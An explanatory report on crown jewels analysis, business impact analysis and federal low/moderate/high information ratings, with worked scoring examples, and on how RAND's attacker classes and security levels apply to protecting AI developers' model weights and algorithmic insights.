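# Crown jewels analysis and information classification: how governments and companies decide what to protect, and how well the methods suit AI developers

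## What are these methods for, and what do their terms mean?

Crown jewels analysis, business impact analysis and information classification are methods organisations use to decide which assets to protect most heavily and who may have access to them. An asset here means anything an organisation relies on or wants to keep, such as a server, a file, a skilled employee or a body of knowledge. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) quotes a US Department of Defense definition that covers people, physical things and information, wherever in the world they are and whoever owns them.

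Crown jewels analysis and information classification help organisations decide what to protect. A ministry or large company runs thousands of systems and holds millions of files, and its security staff have neither the time to examine each one nor the money to defend each one against a determined intruder. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, says in *Crown Jewels Analysis* that designing every asset to keep working through an attack costs too much, so defenders have to find the ones that matter most to the mission. This is harder because, as Kertzner and colleagues point out, often no single person or department fully understands what depends on a given asset.

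### Three traditions

Armed forces start from what must keep working. The US Department of Defense calls this mission assurance, which DoD (2016) describes as a process to protect the "continued function and resilience" of capabilities and assets. The *mission assurance* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same wording, and lists personnel, equipment, facilities, networks, information and supply chains among the things to protect. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) begins its own policy with identifying and prioritising critical missions, functions, systems and supporting assets. Crown jewels analysis takes the same approach. An analyst starts from a mission and traces it down to the equipment it needs. A crown jewel is an asset whose failure, or failure to perform as intended, can cause the mission to fail. MITRE names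 the Air Force, the Navy and the Missile Defense Agency among the users. MITRE's engineers assume an intruder is already inside the network and means to stay, so they aim to keep the mission running during the attack.

Businesses have long planned for fires, floods and failed data centres, which requires knowing what an outage would cost. A business impact analysis is an estimate of what the loss of a process or asset would cost and how fast the cost would grow. NIST (2022) describes outages as the traditional subject of these analyses. In more recent NIST guidance, *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure to disclosure and tampering. In their example, a criminal encrypts a company's records and also threatens to publish them unless the company pays. An analyst who counted only the hours of lost access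 would miss the harm from publication. Several members of the Business Continuity Institute's US chapter met to discuss the guidance, and the title of the resulting article, BCI's *Modern Business Impact Analysis must address confidentiality, integrity, and availability*, shows that they supported the wider scope. Their discussion is weak evidence of what companies do in practice.

Governments also keep secrets by grading information according to the damage its disclosure would do and letting only cleared people read it. In the United States, this system is separate from ordinary government computer security. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) covers all federal information except what an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act requires officials to protect against unauthorised disclosure and mark as classified. It also excludes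 national security systems. A department's payroll records and its war plans therefore fall under different rules.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harm to information under three properties, with definitions that the NIST standards take from US statute. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the information. Integrity means that the information is authentic, not forged, and that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed it. Availability means that the people entitled to the information can get it and use it in time. A hospital patient's medication chart loses confidentiality when a stranger reads it, integrity when someone changes a dose, and availability when the nurse can't open it at the start of the drug round.

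The properties sometimes overlap. The statute puts destruction under integrity, but wiping a file also makes it unavailable, so one act of sabotage can count under both. Theft by copying affects only confidentiality, because the owner still has the file, unaltered and ready for use. An organisation that watches only for outages may therefore never notice the theft.

Mission planners and continuity planners have mostly focused on availability and integrity, while people who protect state secrets have mostly focused on confidentiality. This explains much of the difference between their lists of valuable assets.

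### Criticality and sensitivity

Criticality is how much an organisation's mission suffers if an asset fails or misbehaves. Sensitivity is how much harm follows if an unauthorised person obtains it. A restaurant's cold store is critical because the kitchen would close within a day without it, but it isn't sensitive, since any customer could guess that it exists. The owner's list of staff salaries is sensitive because it could do lasting harm if it circulated among the staff, but the restaurant could still serve dinner on time without it.

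NIST's own examples follow the same pattern. In one, managers at a power plant find no potential harm from disclosing the live sensor readings that govern electricity distribution, but high potential harm if the readings are altered or missing. In another, a law enforcement agency rates highly sensitive investigative files as high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. This example is less clear-cut than the salary list, since investigators need their files. Most real assets have some of each quality, so it is useful to ask which one dominates.

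Usage varies a little between authors. Quinn and colleagues count an asset as sensitive if outsiders must not disclose *or modify* the information in it. But modification does harm by making the asset misbehave, which is a matter of criticality. Separating sensitivity from criticality is useful because measures that serve one can undermine the other. Critical files are usually protected by keeping spare copies, but each spare copy of a secret file is one more thing to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among 38 ways in which attackers could get at an AI model.

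Both qualities also pass from one asset to another. In Quinn and colleagues' procedure, an asset inherits the priority of the business function it supports, so ordinary networking equipment can rank very high. Similarly, NIST requires agencies to protect password files and cryptographic key information at the level of the most critical or sensitive information on the system, because anyone who has the key can read what it protects.

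### Labels and controls

A classification label records the owner's judgement of how much harm disclosure would do and who should see the document, but it doesn't prevent anyone from copying it. Separate controls protect the document. Access rules determine which accounts can open a file. Encryption makes the file unreadable to anyone without the key. Monitoring gives the security team a record of who opened what and a chance to notice unusual activity. Each control has a gap that the others partly cover. A thief with an employee's password satisfies the access rules, an authorised reader can decrypt the file, and a monitoring team may notice a theft only after it is over.

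American law treats categorising information and protecting it as separate jobs. In 2002 Congress told NIST to set standards for how agencies categorise their information and, as a separate task, to set minimum security requirements for each category. The 2004 standards cover only the first task, so an agency could rate every system correctly under them and be no better protected than before.

Labels are still worth having, because security software needs a way to identify which files to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, recommends linking labels more tightly to controls as attackers get stronger. Against opportunistic hackers, it accepts an informal habit of sharing research only with the teams that need it. Against organised criminals and disloyal employees, it recommends formal sensitivity labels, and tags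 in the file system that restrict what programs can read or write. Against capable state agencies, it recommends that the operating system separate groups of secrets, so that even a privileged administrator in one group cannot open another group's files. The experts consulted for the report were nonetheless more concerned about human sources than technical break-ins, and file tags cannot stop an engineer from revealing secrets in conversation.

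### What an AI developer holds

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier developers, own the ordinary assets of any technology company and some unusual ones.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. For the largest models, the file containing them reaches terabytes. RAND concentrates on weights because they contain the result of all the data, computing power and techniques that went into the model. Its report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. To run the model, the thief needs only its architecture (the structure fixed before training), which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to produce answers.

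RAND calls model weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work, but readers who know the term from MITRE may misunderstand it. MITRE uses it for critical assets, meaning those whose failure could make the mission fail. RAND is concerned with the weights' sensitivity, meaning what an attacker could do with a copy even while the original keeps working.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during or after training. Engineers save checkpoints to resume training after a fault or to compare versions, so a developer holds many more sets of weights than it has products.

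An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include methods for every stage of a model's life, but exclude weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, applies before training starts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a trained model according to people's judgements of its answers. Quantisation makes a finished model cheaper to run by storing its weights at lower precision. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements of this kind halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code and others take a few sentences to explain.

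An inventory can easily go wrong at the start if it defines assets too narrowly. Quinn and colleagues repeat earlier NIST guidance that assets include people, facilities and intellectual property, but in a footnote they define assets, for their own purposes, as the technologies that make up an information system. A developer who used the footnote's definition would list its servers, laptops and data, but leave out what its researchers know.

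Code means the programs a developer uses to prepare data and to train, test and run its models. Much of it embodies insights, but a researcher can explain a method to a rival without copying any code. Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. RAND observes that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they have less exclusive control over it than over weights. Credentials are the passwords, cryptographic keys and access tokens that a system accepts as proof of identity. Under NIST's principle, a credential that opens the store of weights deserves the same protection as the weights.

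### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

The protection a system needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level (SL1 to SL5) for each. A system at SL3, for instance, can likely thwart an OC3 operation.

| Class | Scale of one operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
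|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
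| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Each class includes the abilities of those below it, and each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. They rest largely on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed far more about what attackers in the first three classes can do than about OC4 and OC5. RAND's definition of the top level is correspondingly cautious, requiring only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same attacker classes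 but set separate levels for insights, which need some different controls because they take more varied forms than weights and leak by more routes. A developer that thinks its weights are the likelier target might hold them at level 4 and its insights at level 2, so "SL4" alone doesn't specify which assets it covers.

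## How does crown jewels analysis find the assets a mission depends on?

An organisation has to know which assets its work depends on before it can match its defences to a class of attacker. Analysts using MITRE's crown jewels analysis (CJA) record those dependencies in a layered map. They then use the map in reverse, assuming that a machine has failed and following the damage up through the layers.

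The aim of crown jewels analysis is to limit the harm an attack does. The method neither prevents nor detects attacks, according to Fitzpatrick (2021) in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA)*, a briefing for hospitals worried about ransomware (software that locks an organisation's files until it pays). Kertzner and colleagues suggest using the results to choose which devices to audit first, which operators need more training, where to install spare equipment and in what order to update software.

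### Building the map

The map has four tiers. The top tier holds the mission objectives, usually three to six. In the power supply example in *Crown Jewels Analysis for Industrial Control Systems* (Carter and Kertzner, 2023), one objective is to keep electricity flowing to customers without interruption. The second tier holds the operational tasks that staff carry out to achieve the objectives, such as monitoring the state of the distribution network. The third holds the system functions that equipment performs to make those tasks possible, such as collecting readings from devices in the field. The bottom tier holds the assets that provide the functions, such as servers, controllers, workstations, network switches and cables.

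Some functions are easy to overlook because people don't mention them when describing their tasks. Kertzner and colleagues give the examples of synchronizing clocks, finding network addresses and checking users' identities. An engineer describing how she monitors the grid is unlikely to mention the server that checks her password, but she can't start work without it.

Different people supply each tier. In Fitzpatrick's version, the analysts first read the organisation's documents, talk to senior managers and draft the top two tiers. Senior managers then confirm and rank the objectives, and experienced clinicians confirm the tasks. IT staff and system operators fill in the functions and assets. Once the map is complete, the analysts simulate failures, and in a final round they explore "what if" cases with the managers who own the objectives. Carter and Kertzner's industrial version adds a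 site tour and a questionnaire at the start, and experts do the scoring together in a workshop. Some organisations lack an inventory of their equipment or a diagram of their network, so the analysts may have to produce these during the analysis.

### Scoring and ranking

Once the map exists, managers compare objectives two at a time to say how much each one matters. They use the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty devised for measuring things that have no natural unit. *The Risk-to-Mission Assessment Process (RiskMAP)* (Watters, Morrissey and colleagues, 2009) sets out the arithmetic that CJA uses. On its scale, 1 means that two objectives are equally important, 2 that one is slightly more important, 4 significantly more and 8 far more.

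Suppose objective A is twice as important as B and four times as important as C. The spreadsheet then calculates that B is twice as important as C. Adding up each objective's row of comparisons and dividing by the grand total gives weights of 0.571 for A, 0.286 for B and 0.143 for C. In the usual form of Saaty's process, managers make every comparison and the mathematics smooths out contradictions. MITRE's shortcut saves time and prevents contradictions, but those contradictions could have shown that a manager was unsure.

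The next step is to pass the weights down the map. For this, MITRE adapted Quality Function Deployment, a method Yoji Akao developed in Japan in the 1960s that manufacturers use to translate what customers want into product features. It uses a chain of tables, each linking one tier (the "parents") to the tier below (the "children"). For every pair, the experts judge what happens to the parent if the child fails or doesn't work as intended. They rate the effect on a four-level scale that Kertzner and colleagues take from the US Defense Acquisition Guidebook, and Fitzpatrick gives a default score for each level.

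| Level | Effect on the mission | Meaning for a single dependency | Default score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Total mission failure | The parent cannot be achieved | 95 |
| II | Significant degradation | The parent suffers even with a workaround | 70 |
| III | Partial capability loss | The parent survives through a documented workaround | 30 |
| IV | Negligible or no loss | No effect | 0 |

The scores are conventions that an analyst can change, and one of Fitzpatrick's own sample screens uses 75 instead of 70. A child's weight is the sum, over all its parents, of its score for that parent multiplied by the parent's weight:

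weight of child = Σ (score of child for parent × weight of parent)

The software repeats the sum at each tier until every asset has a weight, then sorts the assets from heaviest to lightest.

Building the map takes a lot of questions. Fitzpatrick gives typical ranges of 20 to 100 tasks, 25 to 125 functions and 40 to 200 assets. Pairing each item with every item in the next tier gives about 1,600 pairs for the smallest map and about 38,000 for the largest. Most pairs score zero, since most assets serve only a few functions, but someone has to know which pairs those are.

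The last technique, Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, comes from reliability engineering. Engineers assume that one component has failed and trace the consequences through the rest of the system. MITRE's software does this for each asset in turn, in a step that Kertzner and colleagues call Mission Impact Analysis. An asset whose simulated failure makes an objective fail is a crown jewel. CJA leaves the likelihood of each failure to a later assessment of threats, so an asset can be a crown jewel even if no intruder could easily reach it.

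Ranking and simulation can identify different assets as critical. Fitzpatrick warns that relative weights show general importance and "do not constitute impact on their own". She says heavy weights tend to confirm what staff already suspected, while the simulation finds little-used assets that the mission can't do without.

### A failed gateway, with numbers

In one of Kertzner and colleagues' examples, a power utility has a gateway that connects its office network to the control network running its equipment. If the gateway fails, the two networks lose contact and staff can no longer monitor distribution properly, which could make the utility less able to supply power safely.

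Kertzner and colleagues give no figures for this, so the scores below are illustrative and use MITRE's default values and weighting rule. The utility has two objectives, uninterrupted distribution and a steady hand-off of power from its supplier. Its managers judge distribution three times as important as the hand-off, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The experts then score three tasks.

| Task | Score for distribution (0.75) | Score for hand-off (0.25) | Weight of task |
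|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor distribution status | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Maintain field equipment | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Control field equipment | 95 | 30 | 78.75 |

The weight for controlling equipment, for example, is 0.75 × 95 plus 0.25 × 30. Three functions support these tasks. The link between the networks is essential (95) to both monitoring and maintenance, because crews plan repairs from data on the office network. Opening and closing breakers, the switches that cut off a circuit, is essential (95) to controlling equipment. Storing past readings is useful to monitoring and maintenance, but staff have a workaround for both (30).

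The link between the networks therefore has a weight of 95 × 70 plus 95 × 30, or 9,500. Breaker operation has a weight of 95 × 78.75, about 7,481, and storage has a weight of 3,000. Each function depends entirely on one asset, so the final multiplication by 95 doesn't change the proportions. The gateway gets 48% of the total weight, the breaker controller 37% and the historian (the database of past readings) 15%.

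Reading the map from the bottom up shows what happens when each asset fails. If the gateway fails, the network link fails, and monitoring and maintenance fail with it. Distribution degrades without monitoring but doesn't fail. If the breaker controller fails, nobody can operate the breakers, so staff lose control of the field equipment and distribution fails. If the historian fails, staff switch to their workarounds and customers notice nothing.

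Only the breaker controller is a crown jewel, although the gateway has the larger weight. Reading down from the distribution objective leads to the same asset, because the objective's strongest line of dependency runs through control and breaker operation to the controller. An analyst reads down to learn what an objective needs and up to learn what a failure would affect.

Fitzpatrick describes a software option that treats every degradation as a failure, and turning it on makes the gateway a crown jewel too. Analysts commonly use this option where lives are at stake, as in crewed spaceflight. A utility might well choose it, because MITRE's example concerns harm to the *safe* supply of power.

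The gateway weighs more because it serves two tasks and the rule adds them up. Watters and colleagues examined this effect with a deliberately lopsided case. One objective depended on a single node (a device on the network) through one chain. Another, equally important, depended on a different node through ten parallel chains. Losing either node would do the same damage to its objective, but the node with ten chains scored ten times as high. When they made the first objective four times as important as the other, the node with ten chains still scored 2.5 times as high.

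Watters and colleagues proposed an alternative that counts only the strongest path from each objective to an asset. For the utility, this ranks the controller first with 46% of the weight and the gateway second with 41%. They thought both rules legitimate. Adding the paths shows how widely an organisation relies on an asset, while the strongest path shows how badly one objective needs it. They advised analysts to choose a rule early and state it, because users consistently read the height of a bar on the chart as absolute importance, which the method was not meant to measure.

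### From an oil refinery to hospitals

MITRE developed this approach in the late 2000s for industrial control systems, in a research programme that the US Department of Homeland Security funded and Dartmouth College managed. A 2008 study by Kertzner, Watters and two colleagues applied it to the systems an oil refinery used to acquire crude oil, and identified which were most critical to keeping the refinery running. The arithmetic was called RiskMAP at the time. Watters and colleagues checked its mathematics in their 2009 report because government projects had also begun to use it.

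In November 2018, Watters and Morrissey described the whole procedure in a MITRE technical report, and Kertzner and colleagues refer readers to it for the details of scoring. Fitzpatrick's 2021 version applies the same structure to healthcare. Her sample objectives are delivering healthcare, meeting standards of care, giving fair access and staying cost-effective, with notional weights from 0.348 down to 0.174. Her sample map links delivering healthcare to managing admissions, then to pieces of information such as the patient's identifier, and then to the hospital's record systems. The industrial version followed in 2022 and 2023.

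Others have adapted the idea. *How to Identify Cyber Critical Systems with a Crown Jewel Analysis*, by the industrial security company Dragos, uses six layers instead of four. It puts pumps and valves in one layer, the controllers that run them in the next and the crown jewels at the bottom. These crown jewels can be data, communication paths or the interfaces through which people operate the plant. *Question 1*, part of a threat modelling guide by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, keeps four steps, starting with mission objectives, and applies them to a fictional ankle monitor that predicts strokes.

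### Spare parts and automated queries

A simple map shows that a task needs a radio, but not whether either of two radios would do. The model in *Mission Dependency Modeling for Cyber Situational Awareness* includes this information by marking each link as "and" or "or". An "and" link means that the parent needs this child along with the others, and an "or" link means that any one of a group is enough. The model also records who owns each asset, where it is, and how critical each link is on a scale from 0 to 100. Heinbockel, Noel and Curbo of MITRE wrote the paper in response to a 2015 NATO request for tools to help commanders during a cyber attack.

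NATO's scenario shows why a commander would want this. A network administrator notices suspicious traffic on a command server, and the security team recommends disconnecting it. But medical evacuation crews rely on a chat service hosted on the same server, and a military operation is about to begin, so somebody has to decide whether the intruder or the outage is more dangerous.

Heinbockel and colleagues stored their map in a graph database, which holds items and the links between them, and searched it with a MITRE tool called CyGraph. A single query can list everything a mission needs, or everything that losing one asset would affect. Their query for the command server showed a chain of dependencies with no backup, running from the server to the service that tells crews where their target is. Losing the server would partly disable planning and the land-based evacuation, and the whole search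 and rescue mission would fail. When they removed a satellite link instead, voice communication survived because another route could carry it. Another query showed that losing a single radar antenna could make one of the three objectives fail.

They also list what a commander might do next, in rising order of effort: bring up a spare server, borrow a neighbouring region's chat service or switch to radio, and ask another command to fly the mission. This helps more during an attack than a ranked list of assets. CyGraph automates queries of the map, but people still have to build it. The model was partial and described an invented scenario. Heinbockel and colleagues expected it to feature in a demonstration at a NATO test site, and report no comparison with a real outage.

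Fitzpatrick's simulation can also miss assets that have spares, because it fails assets one at a time. If two identical servers back each other up, losing either one does no harm, so neither looks like a crown jewel. But an intruder who can disable one can often disable the other, because both run the same software. Kertzner and colleagues say their simulation can fail several assets at once, but an organisation with 200 assets has 19,900 possible pairs, so an analyst who understands how attackers work still has to choose which combinations to test.

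### How far can anyone trust the result?

MITRE describes CJA as "rigorous, repeatable", and this is true of the arithmetic, since the software always produces the same list from the same scores. But people assign the scores, and in the gateway example a single score decides the outcome. If the experts had called monitoring essential to distribution and scored it 95 instead of 70, the gateway would have been a crown jewel under the same settings.

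In *On the Sensitivity of Cyber Assessment Methodologies* (2019), Rowe, Miniter and Norman, also MITRE staff, point out that two experts are likely to rank the same items differently, and that one expert may answer differently on different days. They argue that breaking a big judgement into many small ones should help, because people vary less on narrow questions. CJA does this, and they describe its questioning as lengthy compared with other methods. Even so, they think a reasonable decision-maker might stay sceptical, since small differences in the inputs can still reorder the final list.

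Their remedy is to have experts record how sure they are of each score, then recalculate the ranking many times with scores drawn from the range each expert thinks possible. They demonstrated it on a different MITRE method, which ranks possible attacks by dividing impact by difficulty. One attack scored 1.625, but its score ranged from about 1.2 to 2.6 once they included the assessor's stated doubts. An analyst could do the same with a crown jewels map.

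Carter and Kertzner worry instead that people who have run a system for years hold fixed and possibly mistaken ideas about which parts matter. They therefore ask only about neighbouring pairs, such as how losing one function would affect one task. An engineer attached to a particular server can't simply put it at the top of the list, because its rank depends on many separate answers. They also have the group discuss its differences until it agrees on each score. This draws on more people's knowledge, but a single score may hide real disagreement, and junior staff may defer to whoever has been there longest. Rowe and colleagues suggest recording the spread of opinion, which would keep information that a single score loses.

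MITRE has published little evidence of how accurate CJA is. Watters and colleagues tested their version of Saaty's process on an example with a known answer, in which a person estimates the relative areas of five shapes. The average error was 0.0034, against 0.0052 for Saaty's own calculation. This single example tests only how the objectives get their weights. For the rest of the method, they report that the charts proved adequate in several field trials and that users often spotted and corrected their own mistakes when they saw the results drawn. Neither Fitzpatrick nor the paper on the industrial version describes having two teams analyse the same mission separately, or comparing a predicted impact with what happened in a real failure. Rowe and colleagues name a statistic that could measure agreement between assessors, but they don't apply it to CJA. They assume that methods sponsors keep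 using have some value. That is reasonable, but a sponsor may be satisfied with a map because it confirms what they already believed.

Missing knowledge is harder to handle than disagreement. If nobody in the workshop knows that a billing system relies on an old file server, the pair gets a zero and the simulation shows no harm to billing when the server fails. Interviewing people from every part of the organisation, as Kertzner and colleagues recommend, makes such gaps less likely but can't show that none remain.

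Maps also go out of date as engineers replace servers and managers change their priorities. Fitzpatrick's answer is for the organisation to keep the model and reuse it as needed, and Heinbockel and colleagues planned to connect theirs to live data. Either way, someone has to keep redoing the scoring. *BluGen*, by Llansó, McNeil and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes this kind of security engineering as manually intensive, which affects cost and repeatability. Their software produces a first set of risks and recommended defences for engineers to start from. The scale also doesn't account for time, so a server that is down for a minute gets the same score as one that is down for a month. Estimating the difference in cost requires a business impact analysis.

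### Disclosure

Everything so far concerns assets that stop working or work wrongly, so the experts who score them have no reason to think about theft by copying. MITRE's engineers saw this early, because although the industrial firms they first worked with cared most about integrity and availability, several were so concerned about secrecy that they didn't want anyone to know they were taking part.

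Watters and colleagues therefore designed an extension that gives each information asset three scores instead of one, for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In their example, a company is planning a surprise product launch, and the asset is the file of launch details. They score the file 100 for confidentiality, because a leak would destroy the opportunity for good. Integrity and availability each score 70, because errors would mean rework and losing access would slow urgent preparations. The confidentiality score applies whether or not the company ever discovers the leak. Watters and colleagues also had analysts score the communication links between devices, since a thief can copy data in transit.

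They conceded that scoring everything three times could be "a daunting effort", and built software to make it easier. But checking the mathematics was raising more fundamental questions and used much of the budget, so they stopped work on the extension once they had demonstrated the concept. The versions that MITRE presented between 2021 and 2023 define a crown jewel only in terms of failure. Their third tier also usually holds system functions, whereas the 2009 version's held information. Asking what would happen if a stranger obtained it makes sense for information such as a launch plan, but much less sense for a function such as polling a field device.

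Even the extension scores a disclosure only by its effect on the organisation's own tasks, so a theft that doesn't affect those tasks scores zero, however much the thief gains or a third party suffers. A hospital, for example, could admit and treat patients as usual the day after someone copied all their records. The same gap matters a good deal for AI developers' model weights.

An academic alternative leaves more room for this. In *MISSION AWARE*, Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues (2017) begin by asking commanders, operators and other interested parties which outcomes they would find unacceptable. The analysts then work out which actions could lead to those outcomes and in which circumstances, including cases where every component is working properly. They tried the method on a drone reconnaissance mission. A stolen file can go on the list as easily as a crashed drone, and the analysts label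 the components and data flows in their model with the security properties that matter for them. Like MITRE's analysts, they depend on what participants think to mention.

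## How do business impact analysis and federal ratings score a loss?

A business impact analysis (BIA) estimates how a loss grows over time, which a crown jewels map does not show. Continuity planners use the estimate to decide how quickly each system must be restored after a failure and how much to spend on backups and spare equipment. The US government grades its ordinary computer systems by the worst harm that losing them could cause, and since 2015 it has kept a separate list of the most important ones.

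### Setting recovery targets

*Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) divides a business impact analysis into three steps. The planner first lists the processes that a system supports, such as paying invoices or answering the public, and works out with managers what happens if each one stops. The planner then lists everything needed to restart those processes, including people, buildings, software and paper records. Finally, the planner ranks the system's components so that technicians know what to restore first.

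The harm doesn't have to be financial. In Swanson and colleagues' sample analysis, which uses illustrative times, invoice processing can stop for up to 72 hours, and the harm is disruption to more than 1,000 staff. Report preparation can stop for only 30 hours, because the agency's reputation suffers once news outlets take an interest.

Planners express the results as three targets. The maximum tolerable downtime is the longest total interruption that managers will accept for a process. The recovery time objective is the longest that one resource, such as a server, can stay down before it does unacceptable harm to the processes that need it. The recovery point objective is the point in time before the failure to which staff must be able to restore data, so it sets how old the latest backup may be.

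For example, a wholesaler that supplies medicines to pharmacies and takes all its orders through one system would base its targets on its managers' estimates of what an outage would cost.

| Hours since the failure | What goes wrong | Loss per hour | Total loss by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Staff take orders by phone, slowly | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| 4 to 12 | Delivery vans leave half empty | $10,000 | $100,000 |
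| 12 to 24 | Pharmacies switch to other suppliers | $50,000 | $700,000 |

The directors decide that the company can absorb a loss of at most $300,000. The first 12 hours of downtime cost $100,000 and the next four cost $50,000 each, so the total reaches the limit at hour 16, which is the maximum tolerable downtime.

Once the system is running again, staff need four hours to type in the orders they took by phone, and the business isn't back to normal until they finish. The recovery time objective, which is the time technicians have to restore the system, is therefore 12 hours. Swanson and colleagues say the recovery time normally has to be shorter than the tolerable downtime because reprocessing data takes time.

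The failure may also destroy every order entered since the last backup. Staff can reconstruct these over the following days by calling customers, which costs about $6,000 for each hour of missing orders. If the directors will accept a cost of up to $24,000, the recovery point objective is four hours, so the company has to back up its orders at least that often.

The directors can now compare ways of recovering.

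| Option | Cost per year | Time to restore | Total interruption | Loss from one outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape backup | $20,000 | 30 hours | 34 hours | $1,200,000 |
| Standby server | $60,000 | 10 hours | 14 hours | $200,000 |
| Mirrored system | $200,000 | Minutes | Minutes | Close to zero |

Tape fails the target, and the other two meet it. To choose between options, Swanson and colleagues plot the cost of disruption and the cost of recovery against the length of the outage, and look for where the lines cross. The plot is useful, but the crossing point isn't generally the cheapest choice. Total cost is lowest where one more hour of delay adds as much to the loss as it saves on recovery equipment.

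The picture also leaves out how often outages happen. With one serious outage every two years, the standby server costs the wholesaler an average of $160,000 a year and the mirrored system $200,000. With one every year, the standby server costs $260,000 and the mirrored system is cheaper. If serious outages came only once in 50 years, tape would be the cheapest on average, at $44,000, although a single outage would cost four times what the directors say the company can survive. The tolerable downtime is useful because it rules out options that look cheap on average but would ruin the company in a single outage.

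A BIA estimates the harm from a loss, not how often the loss will happen. Quinn and colleagues leave probability to a later risk analysis and tell analysts to assume the worst case when estimating harm, such as a shopping site failing on its busiest day of the year.

### Scoring disclosure and tampering

Restoring a system ends an outage, but it doesn't undo a disclosure. Suppose the wholesaler also keeps a file of the discounts it has negotiated with each pharmacy. Staff could manage without the file for a week, so its tolerable downtime is long. But a rival that obtained it could undercut the company's ten largest contracts, which makes the file one of the most damaging things the company could lose. The three recovery targets don't measure this harm, because each one describes a return to normal.

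Quinn and colleagues have analysts estimate the harm from disclosure, tampering and outage separately. Their February 2025 update made only editorial changes to the version NIST released in 2022. Work passes between three levels of an organisation.

Senior leaders first name the products and processes that the organisation can't do without, and the main assets behind them. They then set a risk appetite, which is the broad amount of risk they will accept in pursuit of the mission. Managers below them turn this into risk tolerance, which is how far performance may fall short of an objective. The wholesaler's directors might accept short interruptions to ordering but almost no risk to customer prices, and the sales manager might turn the limit on price risk into a rule that only a team of six may open the discount file.

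Each system's owner then works out what a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do to the organisation's mission, finances and reputation. Quinn and colleagues want owners to include partial losses, since a system may keep running in a reduced state, and companies often keep using a network that an intruder has entered. The owner records in a BIA register how critical and how sensitive the system is, and why. Quinn and colleagues also suggest recording who runs the system and whom to call, which helps when something goes wrong.

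The results feed into the risk register, where an organisation lists the particular things that could go wrong. Each entry names an asset, a threat to it, a weakness the threat could use, and the consequence. For the discount file, the threat might be a salesperson leaving for a competitor, the weakness a shared folder that all sales staff can open, and the consequence the loss of the ten contracts. The BIA supplies the asset's value and the consequence. Managers combine the registers from each department and pass them up to the leaders, who compare the total with the risk appetite they set. The leaders can then pay for more protection or change the appetite.

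Theft of research is where this approach differs most from older accounting. Quinn and colleagues point out that a company can calculate what it spent developing a product, but that theft of the design could also reduce its future revenue, share price and lead over competitors. A BIA that recorded only the replacement cost would value the design at a fraction of what the company could lose.

The BCI members who discussed the guidance would treat data as a separate class of asset from the software that uses it, because a resource that scores low on availability could rank highest for confidentiality. They would talk to the most senior people before starting and consider each department's answers in the context of the whole mission, since a department's work can be important without being essential. They also want planners to consider effects such as lost trust and market share, as well as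 the usual financial, legal and reputational categories.

The scheme applies availability to applications and other resources, and integrity and confidentiality to data. This division is too neat, because an intruder can alter a program without changing the stored data. If someone changes a payroll program to send one salary in ten to a new account, the program has lost its integrity, but an organisation following the division literally might never score that harm.

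### Low, moderate or high

Federal agencies use a coarser scale. Under FIPS 199, a 2004 NIST standard, an agency rates each type of information as low, moderate or high for each of the three security properties. Low means a loss would have a limited adverse effect, moderate a serious one, and high a severe or catastrophic one. The *Cybersecurity Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2015), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), describes the rating as the worst-case harm to the agency's own operations and assets, to individuals, to other organisations and to the nation.

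Most systems hold several types of information. A system's rating for each property is the highest given to any of them. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then sets the system's overall level at the highest of its three ratings. Security staff call this the high-water mark, and it determines the minimum set of controls the agency starts from.

NIST's power plant example shows the effect. The plant's sensor readings have to be accurate and available but not secret. Suppose the system that holds them also holds the staff rota, which rates low for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

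| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live sensor readings | No harm | High | High |
| Staff rota | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Low | High | High |

The whole system is therefore high-impact, and the plant has to protect the rota accordingly, although losing it would cause only a morning's confusion. The plant also starts from high-level secrecy controls, although nothing on the system needs them.

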